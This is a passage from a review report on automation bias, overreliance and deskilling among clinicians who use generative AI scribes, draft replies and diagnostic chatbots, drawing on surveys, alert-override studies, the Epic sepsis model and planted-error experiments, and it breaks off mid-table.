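# Automation bias, overreliance and skill loss among clinicians who use generative AI

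## What clinicians hand to generative AI, and the ways reliance can go wrong

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound. The most important kind in clinics is the large language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Clinicians now use language models to write up consultations, reply to patients and think through diagnoses and treatments. In nearly all of this work, a clinician decides whether to use what the model produces.

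Safety therefore depends heavily on how well the clinician judges the output. Clinicians may accept text or advice that is wrong because it arrives ready-made and is usually right. Researchers call this automation bias or overreliance. Clinicians who let a machine do part of their work may also get worse at that part over time, and those who start using it as students may never get good at it.

### The three uses

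The most familiar tool is the ambient scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. Related tools summarize a patient's chart or draft discharge instructions and referral letters.

Language models can also draft replies to the messages that patients send their doctors through online portals, which many health systems offer. The clinician then edits and sends the reply, or discards it and writes another. In this report, an AI draft is any text, such as a note or a reply, that a language model writes for a clinician to review, edit and sign or send.

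Many doctors in the United States also put questions about diagnosis and treatment to OpenEvidence, a free chatbot for physicians. The Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, explains that a doctor enters a patient's characteristics and symptoms, and the app lists the most likely diagnoses, followed by the ones it would be most dangerous to miss, with links to the supporting research. Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, started by looking up facts and now treats the app as "a consultant, a thought partner". Doctors don't have to sign anything after such an exchange, and any checking happens in their heads or by following the links.

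### From recording to signed note

Someone has to check an AI scribe's work at a definite point. Suppose a woman sees her doctor about dizziness and mentions halfway through the visit that she stopped taking one of her blood pressure tablets two weeks ago.

The doctor first asks whether the patient minds being recorded. Standard descriptions of these tools include this step, but practice varies. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a survey of British general practitioners (GPs), 63% of the 141 scribe users routinely asked for consent. The software then records the conversation. Some products process the speech live, and others wait until the visit is over (*Beyond human ears*).

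Next, the software picks out what is medically relevant and arranges it as a clinical note. This selection distinguishes a scribe from a dictation machine, and it means that the software also leaves material out. The draft then appears in the patient's electronic record or, with some standalone products, the doctor copies it in by hand. In the sequence described by Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026) in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, the clinician then reviews, edits and signs the draft.

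Errors can occur at several points before that. The software may mishear the name of the tablet. The draft may state that the woman takes it every day when the conversation does not support this, which would be a hallucination, meaning content that the source does not support. Or the draft may not mention the tablet at all, which is an example of missing content, meaning clinically relevant information that an AI draft leaves out. The doctor's review is the last planned chance to catch these errors before the note becomes part of the record. The doctor is well placed to catch them because he or she was in the room, whereas a colleague who opens the note a month later may have no other account of the visit.

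A clinician who signs an entry attests that it is theirs and is accurate. Law and professional rules determine what the signature commits them to.

### How many clinicians use these tools

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which questioned 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, gives the fullest recent breakdown for the United States. In it, 72% of physicians named at least one AI tool they use at work; the equivalent share in 2024 was 48%. The 72% is a better figure than the survey's headline 81%, which also counts the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers.

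| Use that physicians report in their own practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patient portal messages | 9% | 19% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

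The figures are self-reported, and the association changed its list of tools between the two surveys, so the growth is approximate. The categories also do not separate generative AI from older software, which matters most for "assistive diagnosis".

A later report from Doximity, an online network for physicians, also found that more than 65% of physicians use AI daily or weekly, according to Hughes (2026) in *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*. In November, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* that a new survey found use had surged during the year and many physicians used AI in making clinical decisions.

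The Times article reported that more than half of American physicians regularly use OpenEvidence, and the company counted 30 million questions and consultations in one month. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* cites an NBC News figure of about 65% for April 2026. These shares, for a single app, are hard to reconcile with the 17% of doctors who told the American Medical Association that they use assistive diagnosis. Many doctors probably think of the app as a way to look up research, which would put it in the top row of the table.

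According to Newsroom America's *Study* (2026), a Harvard Gazette report described 556,200 doctors using AI, many of them for questions outside their expertise. Doctors are least equipped to spot a bad answer to such questions, so who asks, and about what, may matter as much as how many doctors use AI.

Adoption figures for AI scribes depend heavily on what is counted. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports an adoption rate of 62.6% in June 2025 among hospitals that use Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic records. But it counts a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had installed or was installing a scribe, so the rate is weak evidence of whether any individual doctor uses one. One academic health system offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025, and by the end of March 20.1% of visit notes included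 scribe text, according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026).

The Cleveland Clinic reports far heavier use. Of 6,130 eligible clinicians there, 4,826 had used the scribe at least once, and after a year, those who had used it at least 50 times turned it on for 70% of eligible visits. The 70% therefore leaves out people who tried the tool and dropped it. The vendor's staff also co-wrote the paper. Still, the share of visits is the useful measure here, because every visit with a scribe produces another draft to check.

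British figures are lower and somewhat older. In August 2025, Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,003 GPs and found that 14% used a scribe and another 39% intended to. Their sample probably leans towards doctors who are comfortable online. The Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, added questions on AI of any kind to a 2025 survey by the Royal College of General Practitioners, and 2,108 GPs answered. The college reported the results in *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, and the Clinical Services Journal's article of the same title breaks down the 28% who use AI: 13% had tools from their practice, 11% had found their own, such as ChatGPT, and 4% used both. So more than half of these users relied at least partly on tools their practice had not supplied.

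### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The idea predates language models by decades. Planes still crashed after autopilots were introduced, which *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, attributes partly to complacent crews and to imperfect automated guidance that impaired their decisions. The definition that later authors quote most comes from Mosier and colleagues. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes it as the use of "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a pilot relying on such a heuristic, or mental shortcut, treats the absence of a warning light as proof that nothing is wrong and stops reading the instruments.

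As medicine adopted its own automation, researchers looked for automation bias among radiologists using software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, doctors reading computer interpretations of electrocardiograms, and prescribers whose software warns of dangerous drug combinations. But most of the research still came from aviation and industrial process control when Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) reviewed the field in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*.

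Researchers don't agree on why people follow bad automated advice. Some people skip the information that would show it is wrong. Others look at all the information they need and follow the advice anyway, which human factors researchers call looking but not seeing. Reminding clinicians to check will therefore probably help only some of them.

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* uses a related term, automation complacency, for the conditions under which people are least likely to catch a machine's errors: the system has generally been reliable, the user is juggling several tasks, and the shift is nearly over. These conditions often occur together in many clinics.

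Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a clinician acts on wrong AI output. *Black Box Warning* gives the example of a doctor who, on a model's recommendation, starts HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection, a serious fungal disease. In an omission error, a clinician misses a problem or fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. For example, a doctor who relies on prescribing software may order a medicine that is dangerous for the patient because no alert appeared.

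Sources use these terms differently. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*, for instance, uses "omission" and "commission" for faults in the note itself, where something is absent or wrongly added. In this report, those faults are missing content and hallucination, and "omission error" and "commission error" refer only to what the clinician does. The distinction matters because a doctor who notices that a draft leaves out an allergy and puts it back has not made an omission error.

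### Overreliance and justified reliance

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output when the clinician could have recognized the error. Accepting correct advice is the right decision, and a clinician who rejects it out of suspicion may harm the patient.

Overreliance is hard to measure from how often clinicians accept a tool's suggestions. Suppose a tool gives 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right. One doctor rejects eight wrong suggestions and accepts the other two errors. Another doctor rejects eight right suggestions and accepts all ten errors. Both have accepted 92% of the suggestions, so their acceptance rates don't reveal the difference, however large the sample. To find it, someone has to identify the wrong suggestions and check how many of them each doctor accepted.

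Lyell and colleagues studied this problem in a prescribing experiment with 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students worked through nine invented cases, each with a list of medicines to prescribe. One medicine on every list was dangerous for that patient. In three cases, the software correctly warned about it. In another three, the software gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The remaining three cases had no alerts.

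The cases without alerts provide a baseline, because some students will miss a dangerous drug whatever the software does. Only the additional misses under faulty alerts count as evidence of automation bias. The students could have caught the faulty alerts, since the system included a standard drug reference and they were instructed to double-check against it. An experimenter can do something similar with a language model by using a seeded error, a mistake that researchers put into AI output to see whether clinicians catch it.

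In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes good reliance as calibrated. The clinician forms a view before consulting the system, treats the output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement. When reliance is uncalibrated, the output comes to anchor the clinician's judgement, and the clinician settles disagreements by deferring to it. Sánchez presents these as two ends of a scale rather than two types of clinician. The description fits diagnostic questions better than notes, since few clinicians draft a note in their head before reading the AI scribe's version.

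### Three ways to lose out on a skill

Even a tool that is always right could leave its users worse off when it is unavailable. The relevant measure is unassisted performance, meaning how well a clinician does the task with the AI switched off.

Deskilling is losing a skill one already had. Never-skilling is failing to build a skill because AI did the work during training. Mis-skilling is learning an AI's errors or biases as if they were sound practice. The University of Wisconsin's *Questions on AI in education* (2026) gives much the same definitions. OnlineMedEd's *Deskilling, Never-Skilling, Mis-Skilling* traces the grouping of the three terms to a 2025 framework in the New England Journal of Medicine.

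Researchers need different comparisons to detect deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling. To show deskilling, they need a measurement from before the tool arrived. Never-skilling leaves no earlier level to compare with, so they have to find similar trainees who learned without AI, and these are becoming scarcer. A clinician affected by mis-skilling could still have a good average score, because the problem shows up only on the points that the AI gets wrong.

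In the American Medical Association's survey, 70% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about skill loss among current students and residents (doctors in specialist training), while 28% were that concerned about losing their own skills.

### Why the evidence comes in different kinds

Sánchez points out that a model's accuracy does not establish how accurate a clinician will be when using it. Measuring how well clinicians perform with the tool and how well they perform after it is removed requires a different kind of study for each.

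Experiments with seeded errors can measure overreliance directly because the researchers know where the mistakes are. But the conditions are artificial. Participants know someone is watching, no real patient is at risk, and errors may be far more common than in a working clinic.

Records from deployed tools, by contrast, show what thousands of clinicians did with real drafts on busy days, but they don't show on their own whether the drafts were right. A doctor who signs a note unchanged may have read every line and found nothing to fix, or may not have read it.

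Before-and-after studies can follow clinicians' unassisted performance over months or years, which a single experimental session cannot. But staff, patients and workloads also change over that time, and any of these changes could affect the results. Sánchez therefore classes such comparisons as a "signal", a reason to investigate further, and reserves "demonstrated" for randomised or prospective studies with a proper comparison group.

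Studies of learners have the added difficulty that a student's high score with AI may not reflect lasting learning. Theory can suggest why clinicians miss errors, and so where to look for them, but not how often this happens. Laws and professional codes establish who is responsible for a signed note, but they don't show whether anyone read it closely. Testing whether a change to the tool's interface makes errors easier to catch requires drafts with known errors.

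## Theory: why fluent text is harder to check than an alert or a risk score

Computers advised clinicians long before language models existed, mostly through pop-up alerts and numerical risk scores. Researchers know a good deal about how clinicians respond to these alerts and scores, so they are a useful comparison for AI-generated text.

Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin comes into hospital with a fever. His doctor orders an antibiotic, and an alert warns that the drug can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. A model running in the background scores his risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 30 out of 100. A language model has summarized his chart in a paragraph covering his heart condition, medicines, recent blood tests, allergies and last admission.

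| | Pop-up alert | Risk score | Paragraph of prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it claims | This drug is dangerous for this patient | This patient has a certain level of risk | Many things of different kinds |
| How it shows uncertainty | A severity level at most | The number itself, if the model is well calibrated | Words such as "possible", which may not track accuracy |
| What checking costs | Looking up one entry in a drug reference | Examining the patient and perhaps ordering tests | Comparing every statement with the chart, then searching the chart for what is absent |
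| Typical failure | Clinicians dismiss a correct warning among many useless ones | The model performs badly and nobody at the bedside can tell | Clinicians accept a false statement or overlook a gap |

### Alerts are easy to check, but clinicians override most of them

The doctor can check the warfarin alert in under a minute, or may already know about the interaction. Prescribers still override most drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. A smaller meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found an average of 90%. The studies differ so much that neither average is a good estimate for any particular hospital.

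Overriding an alert can be the right decision, for example if the man's doctor knows about the interaction and plans extra blood tests. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the rate of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so a high override rate does not by itself show that patients are at risk.

The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop responding properly because they get too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Researchers rarely measure it directly. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a measurable definition of alert fatigue.

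*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested whether clinicians dismiss alerts because too many are uninformative or because they grow numb to them over time. It used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and roughly 1,000 drug alerts each year, and accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. But seeing more patients made no difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. These results suggest that clinicians were reacting to uninformative alerts rather than simply growing numb.

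If so, clinicians should override better-targeted alerts less often, and some evidence suggests that they do. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, alerts appeared only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers, and clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 (37%). How forcefully the software intervenes probably matters too. At the hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99%. However, the hospital sets its alert levels partly by how dangerous the problem is, so doctors may have been responding to the danger as well as the format.

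### Risk scores and the Epic sepsis model

A risk score is useful only if the model behind it is sound, and a doctor treating one patient can't check that. The score still seems more transparent than an alert because it expresses the uncertainty as a number.

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes, and a score above a chosen threshold sets off an alert. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 paper from the University of Michigan, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model produced alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, but it caught only 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709.

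Of the 6,971 patients the model flagged, 843 (12%) had sepsis. This share is the model's positive predictive value. Doctors would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Alerts also gave doctors little information, since a patient's chance of sepsis was 6.6% overall, 12% with an alert and 5.4% without one.

Sánchez explains that such performance can go unnoticed because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't see how the model performs across a population. A doctor who examines a flagged patient and finds no sepsis can't tell whether the model is right 12% of the time or 50%.

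Epic reported an area under the curve of 76–83% for its model, while the Michigan team found 63%. This measure is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model could therefore be credited with predicting sepsis that clinicians had already spotted. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's response that a higher threshold would reduce false positives. It would, but it would also miss more cases.

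Epic has since released a better version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it at four American health systems and found an area under the curve of 82–92%. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was 13–26%, compared with 7–14% for the old version. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

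Most alerts are still false, largely because sepsis is rare. At one of the four systems, Emory Healthcare, the model flagged only about 6% of patients without sepsis. But these patients outnumbered those with sepsis by about 28 to 1, so three quarters of the flagged patients did not have it.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 to 37. The man's score of 30 would have set off an alert at only two of the four systems.

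Still, the failures of a risk score can come to light. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* recounts that nurses at the University of Michigan complained about too many sepsis alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. Researchers could also compare every score with what happened to the patient. Errors in a paragraph are harder to detect because they don't interrupt anyone and there is no single outcome to check the paragraph against.

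### Why clinicians might miss errors in prose

Clinicians learn to ignore software that gives useless alerts, but they probably come to trust text from a good language model, because it is usually right and they have little reason to check it. Researchers have proposed several more specific mechanisms, but most tests on clinicians used alerts, images or diagnostic advice rather than AI drafts.

The simplest reason is that a paragraph contains many claims. If a summary contains 40 statements and each has a 99% chance of being right, there is about a one in three chance that at least one is wrong, assuming the errors are independent. The doctor can't deal with all 40 in one click, as they could with an alert.

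The evidence on whether volume causes overreliance is mixed. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students sometimes had three medicines to prescribe and sometimes eight. A later analysis of the same experiment, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), found that students spent a smaller share of their time in the drug reference when the list was longer, 19.5% instead of 33.6%. Yet the longer lists did not increase errors from automation bias.

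Another proposed explanation is that fluent text sounds equally confident throughout. A language model can state a guess about a dose in the same tone as the patient's age, so the doctor can't tell from the wording which statements to check. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, their confidence rose even when they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. This is evidence that conversational AI can give clinicians misplaced confidence, but the experiment did not isolate the AI's tone as the cause.

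Readers may also mistake fluency for accuracy. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easy to read. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely. This is still an inference from general psychology, because Sánchez found no study that tested it directly in clinicians.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, has more support. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research that found it in diagnostic work, including radiology, and suggests that seeing a diagnosis at the outset leads doctors to look for features that fit it. It is again an inference that a draft note works the same way.

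Omissions are harder to catch than false sentences, which a reader may notice on the page. If the summary leaves out the man's penicillin allergy, the doctor can't discover this by rereading it, and has to start from the chart or already know about the allergy.

Clinicians using other tools seem to assume that nothing is wrong when the tool flags nothing. Lyell's students were less likely to look up the dangerous medicine when the software failed to flag it than when the software was off. Sánchez describes a small study in which breast-screening readers were less likely to find a cancer the AI had missed when they used the AI than when they did not. Neither study involved prose, but a summary that appears complete could plausibly have a similar effect.

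### The cost of checking

Sánchez offers an explanation that could apply even to a clinician with no psychological bias. When software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can easily check it by looking at the spot. When a language model proposes a diagnosis in prose, checking it takes much the same reasoning as working out the diagnosis unaided. Doctors may then be unable to tell when to accept the advice, even if the model is more accurate than they are. Sánchez calls this a hypothesis because the trials he reviewed did not test it.

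Checking generated text thoroughly is slow. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, evaluators checked explanations that a language model had written for a risk score. They compared each feature the model mentioned, such as a heart rate of 120, with the patient's record. They also read the original notes to see whether the explanation framed the case fairly, and searched for invented details such as homelessness. The explanations gave them several more claims to check than the score alone. *Artificial Authority* reports that physicians in another study needed around 10 minutes to evaluate one AI summary of a patient's records. They were grading it on nine qualities, so an ordinary review would be quicker, but few doctors could spare even half that time for every patient.

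Careful checkers also disagree. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* had experts judge whether individual facts in summaries of cancer research were faithful to the original. Their agreement was only 0.36–0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a study of discharge summaries, a single expert's agreement with the majority of a seven-physician panel was 0.67 on a similar scale.

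An AI draft saves time only if reading and checking it takes less time than doing the task unaided. Fully checking a chart summary means reading the chart, which is the work the summary was meant to replace. So a doctor who saves much time with chart summaries has almost certainly not checked them fully. Visit notes are better suited to AI drafting because the doctor can check the draft against a fresh memory of the visit, which takes much less time than typing the note.

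A sensible doctor might check only what matters most, such as doses and allergies. This could work well if the serious errors are where the doctor expects them, but it would be less likely to catch a false detail in the patient's history or a problem missing from the draft.

Older research gives some support to the argument that automation bias is more likely when output takes more effort to check. Lyell and Coiera's review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), found automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks where checking was complex. But few of the studies it covered tested whether the effect was statistically significant against a control group.

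The effort of checking can't be the whole explanation, though. Lyell's students had a drug reference at hand and knew that it overruled the alerts. When they used the reference, they spent an average of 34% of their time in it with the alerts switched off, 18% with correct alerts and 27% with faulty ones. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* also reports that 45.9% of those who opened the entry contradicting a false alarm still followed the alarm. Making checking easier would do little for people who have already opened the right entry and still follow the alert.

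### The same advice from an AI and from a human expert

All of this could apply to a paragraph written by a colleague. Gaube and colleagues tested whether doctors treat AI advice differently by giving 265 physicians in the United States and Canada eight chest X-rays with short case histories. The physicians were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in it. Each case came with written findings and a suggested diagnosis, which were wrong in two of the eight cases.

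Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some physicians read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both were described as performing on par with experts in the field. Each physician saw only one label throughout.

Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors did about 38% better. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much. Asking doctors whether they trust AI may therefore reveal little about whether they rely on it.

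Some doctors accepted wrong advice more often than others. Among the radiologists, 28% accepted it both times and 28% rejected it both times. Among the other doctors, 42% accepted it both times and 17% rejected it both times. Each doctor saw only two cases with wrong advice, so these figures are a rough guide to individual differences.

The scoring was also generous, because the researchers counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the doctor's alternative was wrong too. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes doctors would have made anyway. It is therefore better evidence for the comparison between labels than for any estimate of how much harm bad advice does.

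Even the comparison between labels is unsettled. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that used the same materials but only correct advice, found that physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. If doctors are somewhat readier to accept advice from a machine, they would be more accurate when the advice is correct but less accurate when it is wrong, which the follow-up did not test.

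The original result counts against one version of the claim that AI text is a special case, that doctors defer to AI because it is AI. They seem to defer to plausible expert advice in general. But both groups read identical text, and the experiment didn't compare a short finding with a long, fluent paragraph, so it doesn't show that the form of the advice is unimportant.

AI text may also differ from a colleague's advice in how it reaches clinicians. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and can question the colleague about it. An AI draft often arrives before the clinician has written anything, and can do so for every patient. Clinicians can ask a chatbot follow-up questions, but then they have to check the text of its answers too. Even if doctors were no more likely to miss an error in an AI draft than in a colleague's note,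 they could miss many more errors in total because they would read many more drafts.

To separate the effect of form from these other differences, researchers would need to show clinicians the same wrong claim as an alert, a score and a paragraph, and count how often the clinicians catch it in each form.

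## Experiments: wrong AI advice and clinical decisions

A randomized trial of diagnosis among doctors in Pakistan is probably the best experiment so far with errors planted in a language model's advice. In other experiments, trainees judged whether a model's answers were right, or doctors treated a series of invented patients and could see for themselves that an AI's classification was wrong.

### Diagnosis with planted errors

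Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which are short written accounts of invented patients. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and conventional medical resources.

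The researchers randomly split the physicians into two groups of 22. One group received error-free recommendations, and the other received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six vignettes. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. If that is right, accepting the errors counts as overreliance.

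Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

| Average score | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning overall | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These figures come from the preprint. Some accounts of the version that NEJM AI published in April 2026 give different figures. For example, the physician Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, gives accuracies of 90% and 76%. Those match the scores for the most likely diagnosis, so they are for a different outcome of the same trial and don't contradict the preprint's figures.

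The outcomes also overlap heavily, because the overall score is mostly another measure of whether physicians picked the right diagnosis. According to a copy of the registration on the website Syfrah (2025), naming the best diagnosis earned 18 points, while each plausible alternative, each correct finding for or against a diagnosis and each sensible next step earned one. An earlier registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the best diagnosis only two points. The overall score is weak evidence that wrong advice also damaged the rest of physicians' reasoning, such as their choice of tests.

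However, the averages probably understate the effect of wrong advice, because they cover all six vignettes and the advice differed in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the vignettes with planted errors was about twice as large, or roughly 29 points for the most likely diagnosis. The true figure would be lower if noticing one error made some physicians distrust the correct recommendations too. It would be higher among physicians who read the wrong advice, since only about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

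The trial was small, and the researchers had originally planned for 25 physicians per group. Still, the preprint's 95% confidence interval for the difference in overall scores is 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

### What the trial can't show about training, or about working without AI

All 44 physicians in the trial had done the AI training, and Sánchez points out that without an untrained group, the trial can't measure what the training achieved. The trial therefore can't support Ashoo's conclusion that the training made no difference to automation bias.

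Qazi and colleagues' results can't show whether training reduced the harm from flawed advice, because all the physicians in the study were trained. They scored 14 points lower with flawed advice than with error-free advice. Training halved the damage if untrained physicians would have scored 28 points lower, but did nothing if they would also have scored 14 points lower. To measure the effect of training, the researchers would have needed to randomly assign physicians to training or no training, give half of each group flawed advice, and check whether it did less damage among the trained physicians.

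The trial shows that physicians were still far from immune to wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training. This is a problem for any hospital that plans to rely on a training course as its main safeguard.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so the gap between the two groups combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. On the vignettes with planted errors, the estimate above implies that about 90% of physicians given right advice chose the best diagnosis, compared with about 62% of those given wrong advice. If 62% would have chosen it without AI, the wrong advice did no harm and the whole gap reflects the benefit of right advice. But the wrong advice lowered the share by 23 percentage points if 85% would have chosen the best diagnosis without AI.

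Other experiments have compared wrong advice with no advice, and their results suggest that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which incorrect AI recommendations made health professionals less accurate than they were without AI. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern among medical students who read misleading explanations.

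### How well junior clinicians recognize errors

Studies that ask clinicians to judge AI output can help show whether they follow wrong advice because they never question it or because they can't tell it is wrong.

In September 2026, npj Digital Medicine published a study of whether junior clinicians could identify hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. According to Ashoo, the clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. Detection was no better when more was at stake for the patient, which suggests that busy doctors can't rely on skimming the trivial parts of an answer and concentrating on the dangerous ones.

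The encounters were simulated, and more senior doctors might do better. But experience may not be enough. Sánchez describes an experiment in which even very experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when given a wrong rating that they believed came from an AI.

A detection rate is also hard to interpret without the rate at which people reject correct output, since someone who flagged every sentence as false would catch every hallucination. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) measured this second rate among doctors training in general practice at four Chinese hospitals.

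The researchers had GPT-4o answer 386 questions from a Chinese examination in general medicine. Senior doctors judged 87 of the responses faulty: 74 had the wrong answer, and 13 had the right answer with a flawed explanation. The researchers then gave the trainees a set of responses, half sound and half faulty, and asked them to mark each as correct, incorrect or uncertain. They collected 142 questionnaires and analysed 137.

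The typical trainee accepted 86% of the sound responses and 74% of the faulty ones. Overall, the trainees judged 55.0% of responses correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

If trainees with these acceptance rates had reviewed all 386 of GPT-4o's responses, they would have caught about 23 of the 87 faulty ones and rejected about 42 sound ones. The review would have reduced the share of faulty responses only slightly, from 22.5% of all responses to 20% of those accepted.

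The researchers excluded five questionnaires "with all correct answers", which is an odd choice if it means they dropped the best performers. It can't have made much difference, because if those five trainees got everything right, including them would only raise the average from 55.0% to 56.6%.

A more serious limitation is that the trainees answered in supervised groups so that they couldn't look anything up. The study therefore tested what they already knew, while a doctor in a clinic can open a textbook or ask a colleague. The trainees were also young, averaging 26, and 35% had never used AI. Those who used it more often tended to judge its answers more strictly, though not necessarily more accurately.

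The pattern of errors is still worrying because the trainees were worst at judging GPT-4o's responses to questions about clinical cases, which it also got wrong most often. It answered 57.0% of these correctly, compared with 80.8% of all the questions.

### Treatment decisions and learning from experience

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors gradually learn which advice to distrust, which would reduce the harm from wrong advice. In two online experiments, 223 physicians had to decide whether to treat patients, but were not asked to diagnose them.

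Each physician saw 60 invented patients with a fictitious disease called Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. After the last patient, the physicians rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 to 100.

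The AI's labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
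|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

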